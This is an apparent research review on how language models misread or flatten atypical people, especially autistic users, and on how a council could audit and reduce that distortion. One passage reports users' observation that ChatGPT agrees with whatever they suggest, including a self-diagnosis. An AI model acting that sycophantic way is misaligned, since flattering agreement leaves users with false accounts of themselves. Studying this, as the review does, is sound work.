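Only a few results involve models interpreting real people's words. In *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether Reddit sentences were ableist towards autistic people. The annotators who had already labelled the sentences also took tests of autistic traits and of attitudes to autism, so the researchers could compare the models with annotators who had many or few autistic traits, and with those who were more accepting or more biased.

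The models matched the labels of biased annotators better than those of accepting annotators or annotators with many autistic traits. The results use standardised scores, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Asking a model to take an autistic person's perspective, or giving it labelled examples, made little difference.

The models often flagged "aspie" and "autie" as ableist even when writers used these words for themselves, which clearly misreads the writers. They also accepted descriptions of autism as an illness or deficit, despite 58 examples in which people had labelled such language as anti-autistic. Whether that is an error depends partly on one's view of autism. When someone compared talking to neurotypical people to playing chess with a colour they couldn't see, only Gemma 2 recognised a figure of speech. The DeepSeek model's explanation was that the sentence "normalizes autism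 by comparing it to invisibility".

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues conclude that the models react to keywords and neglect context. The labels partly support this. The explanations are weaker evidence because the prompt limited them to fewer than five words, and a person with so little space might also just name a keyword.

The rewriting study includes a similar comparison for 15 disputed sentences. Two autistic annotators understood "Was autism speak good back in the day" as a sincere question about the organisation Autism Speaks, while a Mistral model interpreted it as a question about how autistic people talk. In another sentence, the writer told a funny story about their mother refusing to accept that they were autistic, and a DeepSeek model labelled it ableist. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

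Software can also misread people by wrongly classifying their writing as machine-generated. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) investigated complaints that this happens more often to autistic writers. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 percent of posts from general ones. Because shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7 and 1.2 percent, a difference of five posts per thousand.

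The difference is small but statistically significant. Chambers and Kelley couldn't confirm who was autistic. They also tested one old detector, so the result may not apply to current tools.

In all three tests, the output is a verdict on a piece of text, such as whether it is prejudiced or machine-written. None has a model describe the writer and the writer check the description. The closest evidence is Jang and colleagues' study of autistic people who used a chatbot for advice about communication at work. Wohn and colleagues report that some participants found the chatbot made incorrect assumptions about them, but don't say how often.

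### Why many autistic users like chatbots

Participants in that study nevertheless preferred the chatbot's advice to a person's. They liked its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. Haroon and colleagues add that participants valued its neutrality and privacy. But professionals who reviewed the advice thought it could be misleading or harmful, and that it often seemed to reflect a neurotypical point of view.

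Users can be satisfied with bad advice, as Garcia and colleagues warned when discussing psychiatric patients. But if non-autistic professionals also misread autistic people, their disapproval can't settle whether a chatbot's advice is good either. A chatbot could misjudge autistic users fairly often and still suit them better than the people available to them.

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar reasons in 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. Users praised ChatGPT's patience and used it to make blunt drafts polite enough for work or to explain other people's hints. One user wrote with relief, "I don't have to mask with an AI". Masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in, which many autistic people find exhausting.

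ChatGPT can also do the masking for autistic users. One user came to rely on it for every email and described the result as the "ultimate masking", because colleagues were no longer hearing from the real person. The model did what the user asked by making them sound more conventional, but anyone who judged the user by those emails would get a distorted picture. Other users warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever they suggest, including a self-diagnosis. A model that accepts everything a user writes won't override that user's account of themselves, but it also can't correct the account if it's false.

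In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025), eight regular users of generative AI studied themselves. Their conditions included autism, ADHD and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Each kept a diary for a month in 2024, and when they sorted the entries, they marked good experiences 41 times, bad ones 22 times and mixed ones 14 times. One wrote that AI "won't judge me by default", and several used it to avoid burdening friends or colleagues with questions.

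They also marked an inauthentic voice 14 times. One felt that better access sometimes meant losing their culture, and the group found that this loss of identity affected its non-white members more. Two white members, though, liked working on their writing with AI, and one had learned where their own writing was unclear by seeing the AI rephrase it badly. All eight had studied computer science and already used AI regularly, so the group included no one who had tried chatbots and given up.

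### No single autistic style

Autistic people vary so much that a model can't correct its errors just by learning how autistic people communicate. Some speak fluently, and others speak little or not at all. Haroon and colleagues caution that the directness and literal language in their examples don't apply to all autistic people. Reynolds and colleagues cite estimates that a third to a half of autistic people have an intellectual disability. But in a sample of 301 papers from 2016, only 6 percent of autistic participants had one, and 2 percent spoke little or not at all. Tests based on Reddit posts probably also leave out most people in both groups.

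An autistic writing style is hard to find, even among people who post on Reddit. Chambers and Kelley found that posts from autism forums were very slightly less predictable word by word than other posts, and had very slightly more varied sentences. One autistic student blamed a false accusation of using AI on her own "formulaic" writing, but if such writing were typical of autistic people, the forum posts should have been more predictable and more uniform.

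Autistic readers don't always agree with one another either. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues report that their two autistic annotators gave different labels to 52 of 100 randomly chosen sentences. A researcher who treats either annotator's labels as the autistic perspective would count the other's differing labels as mistakes. A model that learned one autistic style could also misread an autistic person who hints, jokes and loves parties, this time by representing them as more like the average autistic person than they are.

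### ADHD and people without a diagnosis

Ruttenberg's warning covers people with ADHD as well as autistic people, but the myth questionnaire, the advice study, the simulated students, the rewriting task and the test of judging prejudice cover only autism. The evidence on ADHD is mostly about what users want. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) found that people with either condition valued chatbots for practical support and in connection with their identity. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes research in which neurodivergent users often found the default answers too neurotypical and added their own preferences to the instructions.

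People with ADHD may also have different difficulties with language models than autistic people do. In the diary study, a participant with ADHD often gave up on ChatGPT when a task needed too many rounds of correction, and another participant complained that it "just loves essays". An answer that is too long to finish is unhelpful, but it doesn't misrepresent the reader. A model might also misread someone with ADHD, for example by treating a missed deadline as indifference, but the autism studies can't show how often that happens.

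Whether these errors also affect unusual people without a diagnosis depends largely on whether the label or the behaviour causes them. The advice study, the simulated students and the rewriting task all produced their effects by using the word "autistic". Marta's diary mentions no diagnosis, so a model reading it has no such word to react to. But in the advice study, models also changed their recommendations when users stated a trait without a diagnosis. Users would often want this, since someone who says they are introverted has given the model relevant information. It becomes a problem if the model infers a trait the person doesn't have, such as loneliness from Marta's walks.

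Misreadings of tone and meaning are more likely to carry over to other unusual people, since a blunt email can sound hostile whether or not its writer is autistic. The double empathy problem can arise between any two people with different habits of communication. But a researcher who doubts a model's interpretation of an autistic person's writing can ask other autistic people, who may recognise what the writer meant even if they don't always agree. Many other unusual people have no such group to consult. Marta may not know anyone else who spends Christmas as she does, so a researcher might have nobody to ask but her.

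## How to measure the distortion in a given system

Asking Marta can expose one wrong description, but a test of the system that wrote it has to cover many people. Suppose a council uses a chatbot to summarise diaries kept by people who receive care at home. It could audit the chatbot in seven steps:

1. Choose the population and state it in writing.
2. Measure how far each person is from the average, without using the chatbot.
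3. Establish what is true of each person.
4. Have the chatbot describe each person several times from the same diary, because one odd description may be chance.
5. Score the size and direction of the errors.
6. Test whether the errors grow, or lean towards the average, as people get further from it.
7. Score two alternatives in the same way: a description of the average person, used for everyone, and descriptions that people write from the same diaries.

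### Whom to include

Many evaluations fail to specify which people they cover. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent or serve demographic groups. In 36 percent, the researchers didn't define the population their findings applied to, and in 20 percent they gave only an overall result, with no breakdown by group. Only 22 percent included any gender group besides men and women, and 35 percent included a diverse range of racial groups.

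Favourable papers had more of these gaps. Of the papers concluding that models represent people well, 30 percent had no breakdown by group, compared with 10 percent of those concluding the opposite. Of the papers without a defined population, 45 percent were favourable, compared with 22 percent of those explicitly about the United States. These differences don't prove that vague methods produce favourable results, because the reviewers also counted a paper as favourable if it presented a successful way to reduce bias, and many of the papers without a defined population did so.

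Sen and colleagues recommend that researchers name their population and subgroups and report results for each. But their review concerns demographic groups, so researchers could follow this advice and still include nobody like Marta. A random sample would contain few such people. On a bell curve, fewer than 5 in 100 people are more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a sample of 200 would include about nine of them. The council could instead give a short questionnaire to many more people, then invite everyone at the extremes and a random selection of the rest.

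The chatbot should not be used to identify who is atypical. It might classify the atypical people it misrepresents as typical, and its worst errors would then count as errors about typical people. The council can instead identify atypical people from questionnaire answers, or from outlier detection on people's own writing if a different model processes the text. It should also measure each person's distance from the majority separately for each question, since Marta, whose Christmas is unusual, may have an ordinary working week.

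### Three standards of truth

The council can check a description against the person's repeated answers, the person's own verdict or an expert's reading of the diary. Each standard misses something:

| Standard | Best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers the same questions twice | Telling lasting differences from chance | Motives and tone, and any false belief the person holds both times |
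| The person judges the description | Motives and meaning | Behaviour they have forgotten or won't admit, and errors that flatter them |
| An expert reads the whole diary | Omissions and contradictions | Anything the diary leaves out, and norms the expert shares with the model |

Repeating a questionnaire exposes noise but not a consistent bias. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such questionnaires are subject to response biases. For example, someone who overstates their sociability both times gives consistent but wrong answers.

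*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) tested the second standard with 20 employees of one organisation. A model read each person's last 90 days of work meetings and messages, and rated their communication style on 92 statements. The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then reviewed the two sets of ratings side by side, with the model's evidence. They rejected the model's rating in 142 of 411 reviews and changed their own in 73, either adopting the model's rating or choosing one in between. One participant had denied often making people laugh, but accepted it after seeing the model's examples.

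A person's first rating is therefore not always the most accurate. But the employees revised their ratings while looking at the model's reasons, and a persuasive explanation can also lead someone to a less accurate rating. The model overrated desirable traits. On a five-point scale, it scored people 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they scored themselves. Some of the agreement also came from default ratings. When the model found no examples of anger, for instance, the system gave the lowest rating, which most people were happy to accept.

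People also tend to accept vague, positive descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, which *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* calls the Barnum effect. To guard against it, the council could show Marta two descriptions, one of her and one of someone else, without saying which is which. If she finds both equally accurate, her approval is weak evidence of accuracy. She should also describe herself before she sees either.

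Several experts should rate each response, because one person's judgement is unreliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues asked trained raters to judge how well models had interpreted remarks from interviews. The raters could read the full transcript, yet the reliability of a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of three raters raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

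Very unreliable ratings can make an audit almost useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for one set of human ratings averaged by occupation. Under standard assumptions, even the true scores would correlate with those averages at only about √0.093, or 0.30.

### Turning a description into a score

A paragraph about Marta contains no number to compare with her answers, so the council can ask people who have read only the paragraph to fill in the questionnaire as they think she would. If the average answer on enjoying solitude is 4, Marta answers 7, and the readers guess 5, then the paragraph has made her seem two points closer to the average than she is.

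Readers also bias the results toward the ordinary, because they guess something typical wherever the paragraph gives no information. Giving readers human-written descriptions of the same length, under the same conditions, shows how much of the error comes from this guessing and from the need to be brief.

The other comparison, with a description of the average person, serves the same purpose as the comparison with the average answer in the tests of digital twins. Psychologists who study first impressions make a similar comparison. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* distinguishes normative accuracy (matching the average profile) from distinctive accuracy (matching what sets the person apart), and *Who Did I Swipe On?* does the same for impressions formed in online dating. A chatbot that described everyone as the average resident would have only normative accuracy.

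People may not describe others much better than a model does. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), models' scores for mental health problems correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 in earlier research on informants such as friends, relatives and clinicians. But those informants judged different people and had different information, so for a fair comparison, the council's human writers must work from the same diaries as the chatbot.

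### Why a perfect predictor has a slope of 0.61

The obvious way to look for a pull towards the average is to regress predicted deviations on observed ones, but a slope below 1 doesn't prove that the model makes people look too ordinary, and a slope of 1 doesn't prove that there is no distortion. The people with the most extreme answers are partly those whose answers chance pushed outwards that day. Even a model that predicted everyone's usual answers perfectly would therefore have a slope below 1.

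In the Twin-2K-500 survey, where Ahn and colleagues compared answers given about four weeks apart, 61 percent of the variance in deviations was stable. Suppose the observed deviations have a variance of 400, of which 244 is stable and 156 is noise. Now imagine a predictor that knows everyone's stable deviation exactly. Since noise is unrelated to the stable part, the covariance between its predictions and the observed deviations is simply the stable variance:

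slope = covariance / variance of observed deviations = 244 / 400 = 0.61

For people whose answers are 40 points above average, this predictor gives +24.4 on average. That isn't a pull towards the average, because if the same people answered again, their new answers would also average +24.4. Dividing a model's slope by 0.61 shows how much of people's stable differences its predictions preserve:

| Predictor | Average prediction for people at +40 | Slope | Slope divided by 0.61 |
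|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stable deviation | +24.4 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Half the stable deviation | +12.2 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Average for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 times the stable deviation | +31.7 | 0.79 | 1.3 |

Only a slope below 0.61 indicates a pull towards the average. The last predictor exaggerates everyone's peculiarities, yet an auditor who expected a slope of 1 would conclude that it makes people too ordinary. Ahn and colleagues plot GPT-4.1's predictions for the megastudy beside a line with a slope of 1, labelled as perfect prediction. If answers there were as stable as in the survey, 0.61 would be a fairer standard. The model would still fall far short, since the earlier rough estimate of its slope was 0.15, about a quarter of a perfect predictor's.

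The figure of 61 percent comes from 49 survey questions, and habits such as Christmas walks may be much more stable, so the council needs to ask its own participants the same questions twice. It can group people by their first answers, then compare the model's average prediction for each group with the group's average second answer. This corrects for noise without any division. The diary should come from a different week than either questionnaire, because a bad mood that affected both the diary and a questionnaire would make the model look better than it is.

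Underestimating stability makes distortion look smaller than it is. If 80 percent of the variance is stable and the slope is 0.4, the model preserves half of people's differences. An auditor who assumed 50 percent would calculate 0.4 / 0.5 and report that it preserves 80 percent. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar over-correction when researchers compare patterns in models' answers with patterns in people's. It also recommends reporting the intercept, the prediction when the human value is zero. A chatbot that made everyone sound ten points kinder could have a perfect slope, so the error would appear only in the intercept.

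A low slope doesn't show whether the model lacked information or underused it. Regressing the observed deviations on the predictions can help distinguish the two. A model that makes the best use of limited information gets a slope of 1 in this regression, because the people it predicts to be 10 points above the mean do average 10 points above it. The predictor that halves everyone's stable deviation gets a slope of 2, which shows that it had information it didn't use. For the megastudy, the published correlation and spread imply a slope of about 0.24 / 0.63, or 0.38, as expected if the predictions were too extreme for the information the model had.

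### Coding the descriptions

To judge whether a description treats a difference as a fault, coders have to compare the description with the diary, using codes such as the six proposed earlier. Questionnaire scores can't show this. The coders shouldn't know the person's questionnaire results or whether a model wrote the description. Blinding is never complete, because anyone who reads about a solitary Christmas can guess that it is unusual. It helps to have one coder list the claims in the description without seeing the diary and another check each claim against the diary.

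Some coders should come from the group described, such as autistic coders for descriptions of autistic people. For Marta, the council could use its screening questionnaire to find other people who choose to spend holidays alone. It should recruit several, since they may disagree.

Paired texts make the comparison more precise. The council could copy Marta's diary and change only the Christmas entries, so that she dines with her sisters and enjoys it as much as she enjoyed the walk. The chatbot's two descriptions should then differ only about Christmas, so coders need to check each one against its own version of the diary. If the chatbot calls Marta close to her sisters in one version and guarded with them in the other, the walk has affected how it interprets the unchanged entries.

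Rickman took two precautions with the gender-swapped care records that would also be useful here. Rickman discarded pairs if the two versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, apart from gendered words. Rickman also tested three programs for measuring emotional tone on the original pairs before using them on the summaries, and dropped one that gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender. The council should likewise have its coders read some pairs of equally accurate descriptions, to check that they don't mark the unusual version more harshly.

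The council should report kappa for each code, since coders may agree well about omissions and hardly at all about whether a remark describes a fault. It should also report the results separately for each code. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) similarly separates models' ratings of Standard Dutch and Straattaal, a variety spoken across ethnic groups, into six attributes. For most of the models, the stereotyped differences were especially large for social class, at more than 40 units on average. A single average over all the attributes would have hidden this.

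### Adding and removing evidence

To tell the three failures apart, the council can change what the diary reveals and see which errors remain:

| Version of the diary | Accurate description | Failure the version can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No entries from November to February | Leaves Marta's Christmas open | A guess made in ignorance |
| Four Christmas walks, with no comment on them | Reports the walks | Overridden evidence, if the chatbot still predicts a family dinner |
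| Four walks, and a statement that she loves them and isn't lonely | Reports the walks and her enjoyment | Difference described as a fault, if the chatbot still suggests isolation |
| Four walks, each followed by weeks of regret | Reports the regret | Real distress overlooked |

If the family dinner disappears once the diary mentions the walks, missing information caused the error. The last version is needed because a chatbot that never mentioned loneliness would pass the third test even though it would let down people who need help.

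*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used a similar design to study what models assume about their users. In 14,000 simulated conversations, the user either stated a characteristic such as gender or didn't, and then asked about neutral or stereotyped subjects. In one, the user said he was a man and asked about clothing design. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect the model's assumptions in its internal representations.

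When users didn't mention their race, Gemma 2's representations indicated an Asian user in 98.8 percent of conversations about stereotypically Asian subjects, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral ones. The model inferred race from a stereotype. When users stated their gender but discussed subjects associated with another gender, Llama 3.1's representations indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of cases, which is closer to overriding what users said about themselves.

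The models rarely revealed these assumptions when the user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?" They revealed more in response to indirect requests, such as for advice or a story about the user. After conversations that clashed with the user's stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 8 to 26 percent of answers to such requests. An auditor should therefore examine the descriptions a chatbot writes and not rely on asking what it assumes. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to larger ones.

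*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) offers a formula that suits such tests. It defines bias as 1 divided by a standard measure of the difference between the model's probabilities with and without the input. Suppose a model gives a family dinner a probability of 90 percent without the diary. If four recorded walks lower this only to 80 percent, the difference is 0.044 and the bias is 22.5. If they lower it to 5 percent, the difference is 1.99 and the bias is 0.5. The formula measures whether the model responds to evidence but not whether the response is correct, so the council would still need to know what Marta does. Resnik also points out that bias in this sense can be harmless. If the diary contains nothing about Christmas, for example, the probabilities shouldn't change.

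### Whether a model can do the coding

Coding thousands of descriptions by hand is expensive, so the council may want a model to do it. Han and colleagues tested how well a model judges interpretations. Five models each wrote one sentence on what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and people rated a sample of 60.

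The judge and the people ranked the five models in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.60. With only five models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Both ranked the same two models lowest, but one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot. People ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked it third.

The judge's errors on individual sentences matter more for an audit. When someone exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People rated the model's sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker hadn't stated the feeling outright. Another speaker said only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People rated that sentence 2.22, and the judge gave it 5. For coherence, the judge gave 59 of the 60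 sentences full marks.

Han and colleagues chose these cases because the disagreement was large, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur. But the errors matter here because a judge that makes them might penalise a description that correctly recognises Marta's joy from an understated entry, and accept an invented motive because it mentions the right subject. The judge was an older model, and a newer one may do better. Han and colleagues recommend using model judges to eliminate the weakest models and having people compare the rest.

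If the council uses a model coder, people need to check the descriptions it didn't flag as well as those it did. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a procedure for correcting a model's labels with a hand-labeled sample. In its example, correcting the cases the model had missed removed all the bias from the result, while correcting false alarms removed none.

Misses could also hide the distortion the council is looking for. Suppose the model codes 500 descriptions of typical people and 500 of atypical people, and correctly flags 50 in each group for presenting a difference as a fault. The two groups look equal. Coders then read a random sample of the unflagged descriptions and find the same fault in 2 percent of those about typical people and 10 percent of those about atypical people. The estimated totals become 59 and 95:

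| | Flagged | Estimated misses | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people | 50 | 2% of 450 = 9 | 59 |
| Atypical people | 50 | 10% of 450 = 45 | 95 |

Random errors in a model's coding can also make a real relationship look weaker. *What Makes a Good Response?* checked for this by adding more noise to its model judges' scores, measuring how the results changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The main finding held, though some smaller effects lost statistical significance. This method can't correct errors caused by a norm that the judge shares with the chatbot, so people who have read Marta's diary still need to check remarks like the one about isolation.

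## Ways to reduce the distortion

Each remedy works on a particular failure, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others:

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A guess made in ignorance | Give the model the person's own words or earlier answers | Tests with thousands of survey participants |
| Overridden evidence | Make summaries quote the record, or offer several interpretations | Indirect |
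| Overridden evidence | Train models in ways that keep raters' disagreement | Working methods, but little evidence about unusual people |
| Difference described as a fault | Explain unusual expression to the reader | One study with 12 users |
| Difference described as a fault | Set rules for when a model may use identity | A proposal with small preliminary studies |
| Any of the three | Certify systems in stages and disclose their limits | Proposals |
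| Any of the three | Let people correct descriptions of themselves | One small workplace study |

### The person's own words

Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTwin*, used a health survey of more than 8,500 people. Participants had written a few sentences in reply to each of four questions, such as what worried them about visiting the doctor. GPT-4o then wrote replies on their behalf, with varying amounts of information. To see how much the texts revealed about people, the researchers trained a smaller model to make predictions from them and correlated its predictions with the true values:

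| What GPT-4o received | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.03 |
| A profile of demographics, behaviour and psychology | 0.12 |
| The profile and the person's replies to the other three questions | 0.27 |
| The profile and all four replies, including the one it had to write | 0.32 |
| No model, only the person's real text | 0.41 |

Including three real replies more than doubled the correlation achieved with the profile alone. But even when GPT-4o was given the original reply, its version was less informative than the original. Rewriting evidently removed some of what set people apart, which is a reason to keep a person's own words in a summary where possible.

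Chen and colleagues compared results by age, gender, race, education and income, but didn't check whether the method helped people with unusual answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did. They predicted the 2023 answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. In the most elaborate version, a program searched each person's earlier answers for those closest in meaning to the new questions and added them to the prompt. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

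| What GPT 5.4 received | Exact matches | Distance from the spread of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Giving the model people's earlier answers brought the overall spread of its predictions noticeably closer to the real one, but raised the share of exact matches by only 2.4 percentage points. Jia and colleagues grouped the real people into clusters by their answers, then did the same with GPT 5.4's predictions. The two sets of clusters agreed no better than chance, however much information the model had received. A realistic spread can therefore hide poor predictions of individuals, as it did with the fine-tuned digital twins.

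Predictions were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. Accuracy hardly varied by gender, age group or household stage, so a fairness check by demographic group would have missed this gap. The gap shows that personal data hadn't solved the problem for the people who most needed help, but it isn't proof of bias, because rare patterns are harder for any method to predict.

The information also has to concern what the model is asked to predict. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 percent of people's answers to dilemmas when given a full one-hour interview and 39.2 percent when given no information. Always choosing the majority's answer would have scored 40.7 percent. The interviews did raise its success at identifying people's personality types from 33 to 54 percent, so they conveyed what people were like but did little to help predict their decisions.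 For a care worker who needs to know about Marta's Christmas, one question about Christmas may be more useful than an hour-long interview about her character.

A short description of someone's values can replace a long list of their answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested descriptions that models wrote from people's own ratings. It found that these held more usable information than demographics and kept at least 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings. A person could also read their profile and object to it, though the paper leaves to later research whether people feel well represented.

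### What labels and extra data cost

Stating someone's identity is cheaper than collecting their words, but it can bring in stereotypes, as when one added sentence about race and gender changed the values that models found in the same life story. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest a test that separates a useful label from a harmful one:

improvement = error without the label − error with the label

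Suppose 60 percent of autistic people in a survey would rather go home than join colleagues for drinks. A model predicts 50 percent when the prompt doesn't mention autism and 95 percent when it does. The label moves the prediction in the right direction, but the error grows from 10 points to 35, so the improvement is −25 points. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, because any large difference a label produces there is the model's error.

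Collecting more personal data also creates a privacy risk, which is greatest for unusual people. The average is a poor guide to them, so a system needs more facts to describe them well, and those facts are more likely to identify them. Marta's neighbours might recognise her from an anonymous diary that mentions walking the coast every Christmas, whereas many people in her town could have written one about a family dinner.

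Constant monitoring of psychiatric patients would track their location, body signals, social contacts and phone use. Garcia and colleagues warn that this data could leak, and that patients who accept occasional check-ins may refuse to be monitored constantly.

An organisation can lessen this problem by keeping less data about each person. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins performed about as well with a summary of roughly 13,000 characters as with a full record of 128,000. But on the stricter test of individual deviations, a summary of people's psychological results did worse than the full record, so deleting detail may still reduce accuracy for people whose answers are unusual.

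### Summaries that quote the record

When a model overrides evidence it already has, one remedy is to make it quote a passage from the record for every claim. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the record, and a person can check that they support the claim. If a summary states that Marta spends Christmas with her sisters, the model will have no entry to quote.

Models can support their claims with quotations. When Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit their interviews, they required an exact quotation for each claim about a transcript, and a program found no misquotations. However, an accurate quotation can still be the wrong evidence. In the healthcare focus group, models sometimes cited a facilitator's words as a patient's. Su and colleagues add that a correct citation doesn't prove that the model relied on it. For example, a model could choose the word "lonely" first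 and then find a sentence about an empty beach to support it.

Quotations also can't show what a summary leaves out. To find omissions, someone has to list the important events in the diary and look for each one in the summary. Having a model summarise each part under fixed headings first may help, as it did for speakers in the middle of parliamentary debates. All this takes time, and quotations expose private sentences to more readers.

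### More than one interpretation

When a passage is ambiguous, the model could give two interpretations with the evidence for each. If the diary records only that Marta turned down an invitation, she may want solitude or she may have quarrelled with her sisters. If the model confidently states only one of these, the care worker won't see that it chose between them.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In one experiment, asking for several answers recovered much of the variety that tuned models normally leave out of creative writing, but the experiment didn't involve descriptions of people. The method could also create unwarranted doubt. If Marta has written that she isn't lonely, a summary that presents loneliness and contentment as equally likely still misrepresents her. A summary should include a second interpretation only when the record allows for it, and even then a busy reader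 may pick the more familiar one.

### Training that keeps disagreement

Preference tuning can turn a 7-to-3 split among raters into nearly unanimous output. Pluralistic alignment methods try to preserve such disagreement. One approach trains several reward models, which are programs that score answers as raters would. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that developers usually group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then train one reward model per group. A newer method skips the grouping and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' split. If three in ten raters described Marta as content, at least one of the reward models would still favour that description.

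According to Wu and Bodhwani, such methods can aim to make a model present the range of views that people hold, answer faithfully from a specified viewpoint, or give each answer as often as people do. Success at one aim doesn't imply success at another. Suppose 70 percent of a town spends Christmas with family, 20 percent with friends and 10 percent alone. A model that predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent is off by only 10 points on a standard measure of distance, but it omits everyone who, like Marta, spends Christmas alone.

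Errors can also cancel out. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group prefer the same option. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50 percent right, even though its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Developers have built and tested many of these methods, but seldom on people who behave unlike the majority. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both an aim and a real group of people to compare the model with. Only four of those tested whether models cover a range of views, and all four looked at a whole population rather than a subgroup. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that untuned models reflect values across countries better than tuned ones. This suggests that tuning loses variety the model had learned, but differences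 between countries reveal little about unusual individuals.

These methods also can't recover a view that raters never saw. If every candidate description calls Marta lonely, raters can disagree about the wording but can't choose a description that calls her content. Even if the methods preserved the raters' disagreement perfectly, they would record what raters think of Marta, and she may not agree with any of them.

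### Explaining unusual expression to the reader

Training a model differently doesn't help if its readers still take a direct remark as an insult. NeuroBridge, a program by Haroon and colleagues, tries to teach the readers. A non-autistic user chats with an AI character who is direct and takes words literally. The program rewrites each user message in three ways, and the user picks the one they think will work best. If the user picks an ambiguous version, such as "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a list of methods. The program then explains both meanings and suggests a clearer question.

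Three autistic students advised on the design in three one-hour meetings. They asked, for example, that the character check what an unclear message meant before answering, as they would themselves. The developers also kept the word "autism" out of their prompts and gave the model examples of the behaviour they wanted, to avoid triggering stereotypes it had learned.

Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tried NeuroBridge in sessions of about 90 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 5.83 for a statement that it had helped them recognise differences in communication, and 5.58 for a statement that it would influence how they talk to autistic people. These ratings are opinions from a single session. Haroon and colleagues didn't test participants' understanding before and after, compare NeuroBridge with another form of training, or observe later conversations with autistic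 people.

Some participants left with stronger stereotypes. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Most considered the portrayal accurate, including people who knew little about autism and couldn't have spotted a mistake. The model was also bad at being blunt, and several participants saw nothing rude in messages meant to provoke them. Training of this kind might help people who check summaries or rate models' answers, but the study didn't test this.

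The advisers improved the program, but a council may not find a similar group of advisers for Marta. For someone like her, designing with the people described may have to mean letting her comment on her own summary.

### When a model may use identity

Developers often try to prevent stereotypes by training models to ignore identity. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher, 2026) argues that this causes errors too. For instance, a model that ignores gender when it interprets a girl's behaviour may overlook autism or ADHD, as clinicians have long done. The paper proposes rules for deciding when identity is relevant. The model would weigh the harm of mentioning identity against the harm of leaving it out, and consider how good the evidence is and who has power over whom. It could then ask a question, set identity aside, describe a group tendency as only a tendency,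 or refuse. It would also invite correction and revise its interpretation in response.

Their preliminary experiment illustrates how group patterns can improve a model's guesses on average but mislead it about people who don't write the way their gender is expected to. GPT-4o guessed whether women or men had written angry reviews of doctors. With ordinary instructions, it answered "woman" nearly every time and was right 53 percent of the time. When prompted to consider emotional expression and style, it was right 62 percent of the time overall and 70 percent of the time when it cited those cues. Even when it cited them, it attributed 42 percent of the men's reviews to women.

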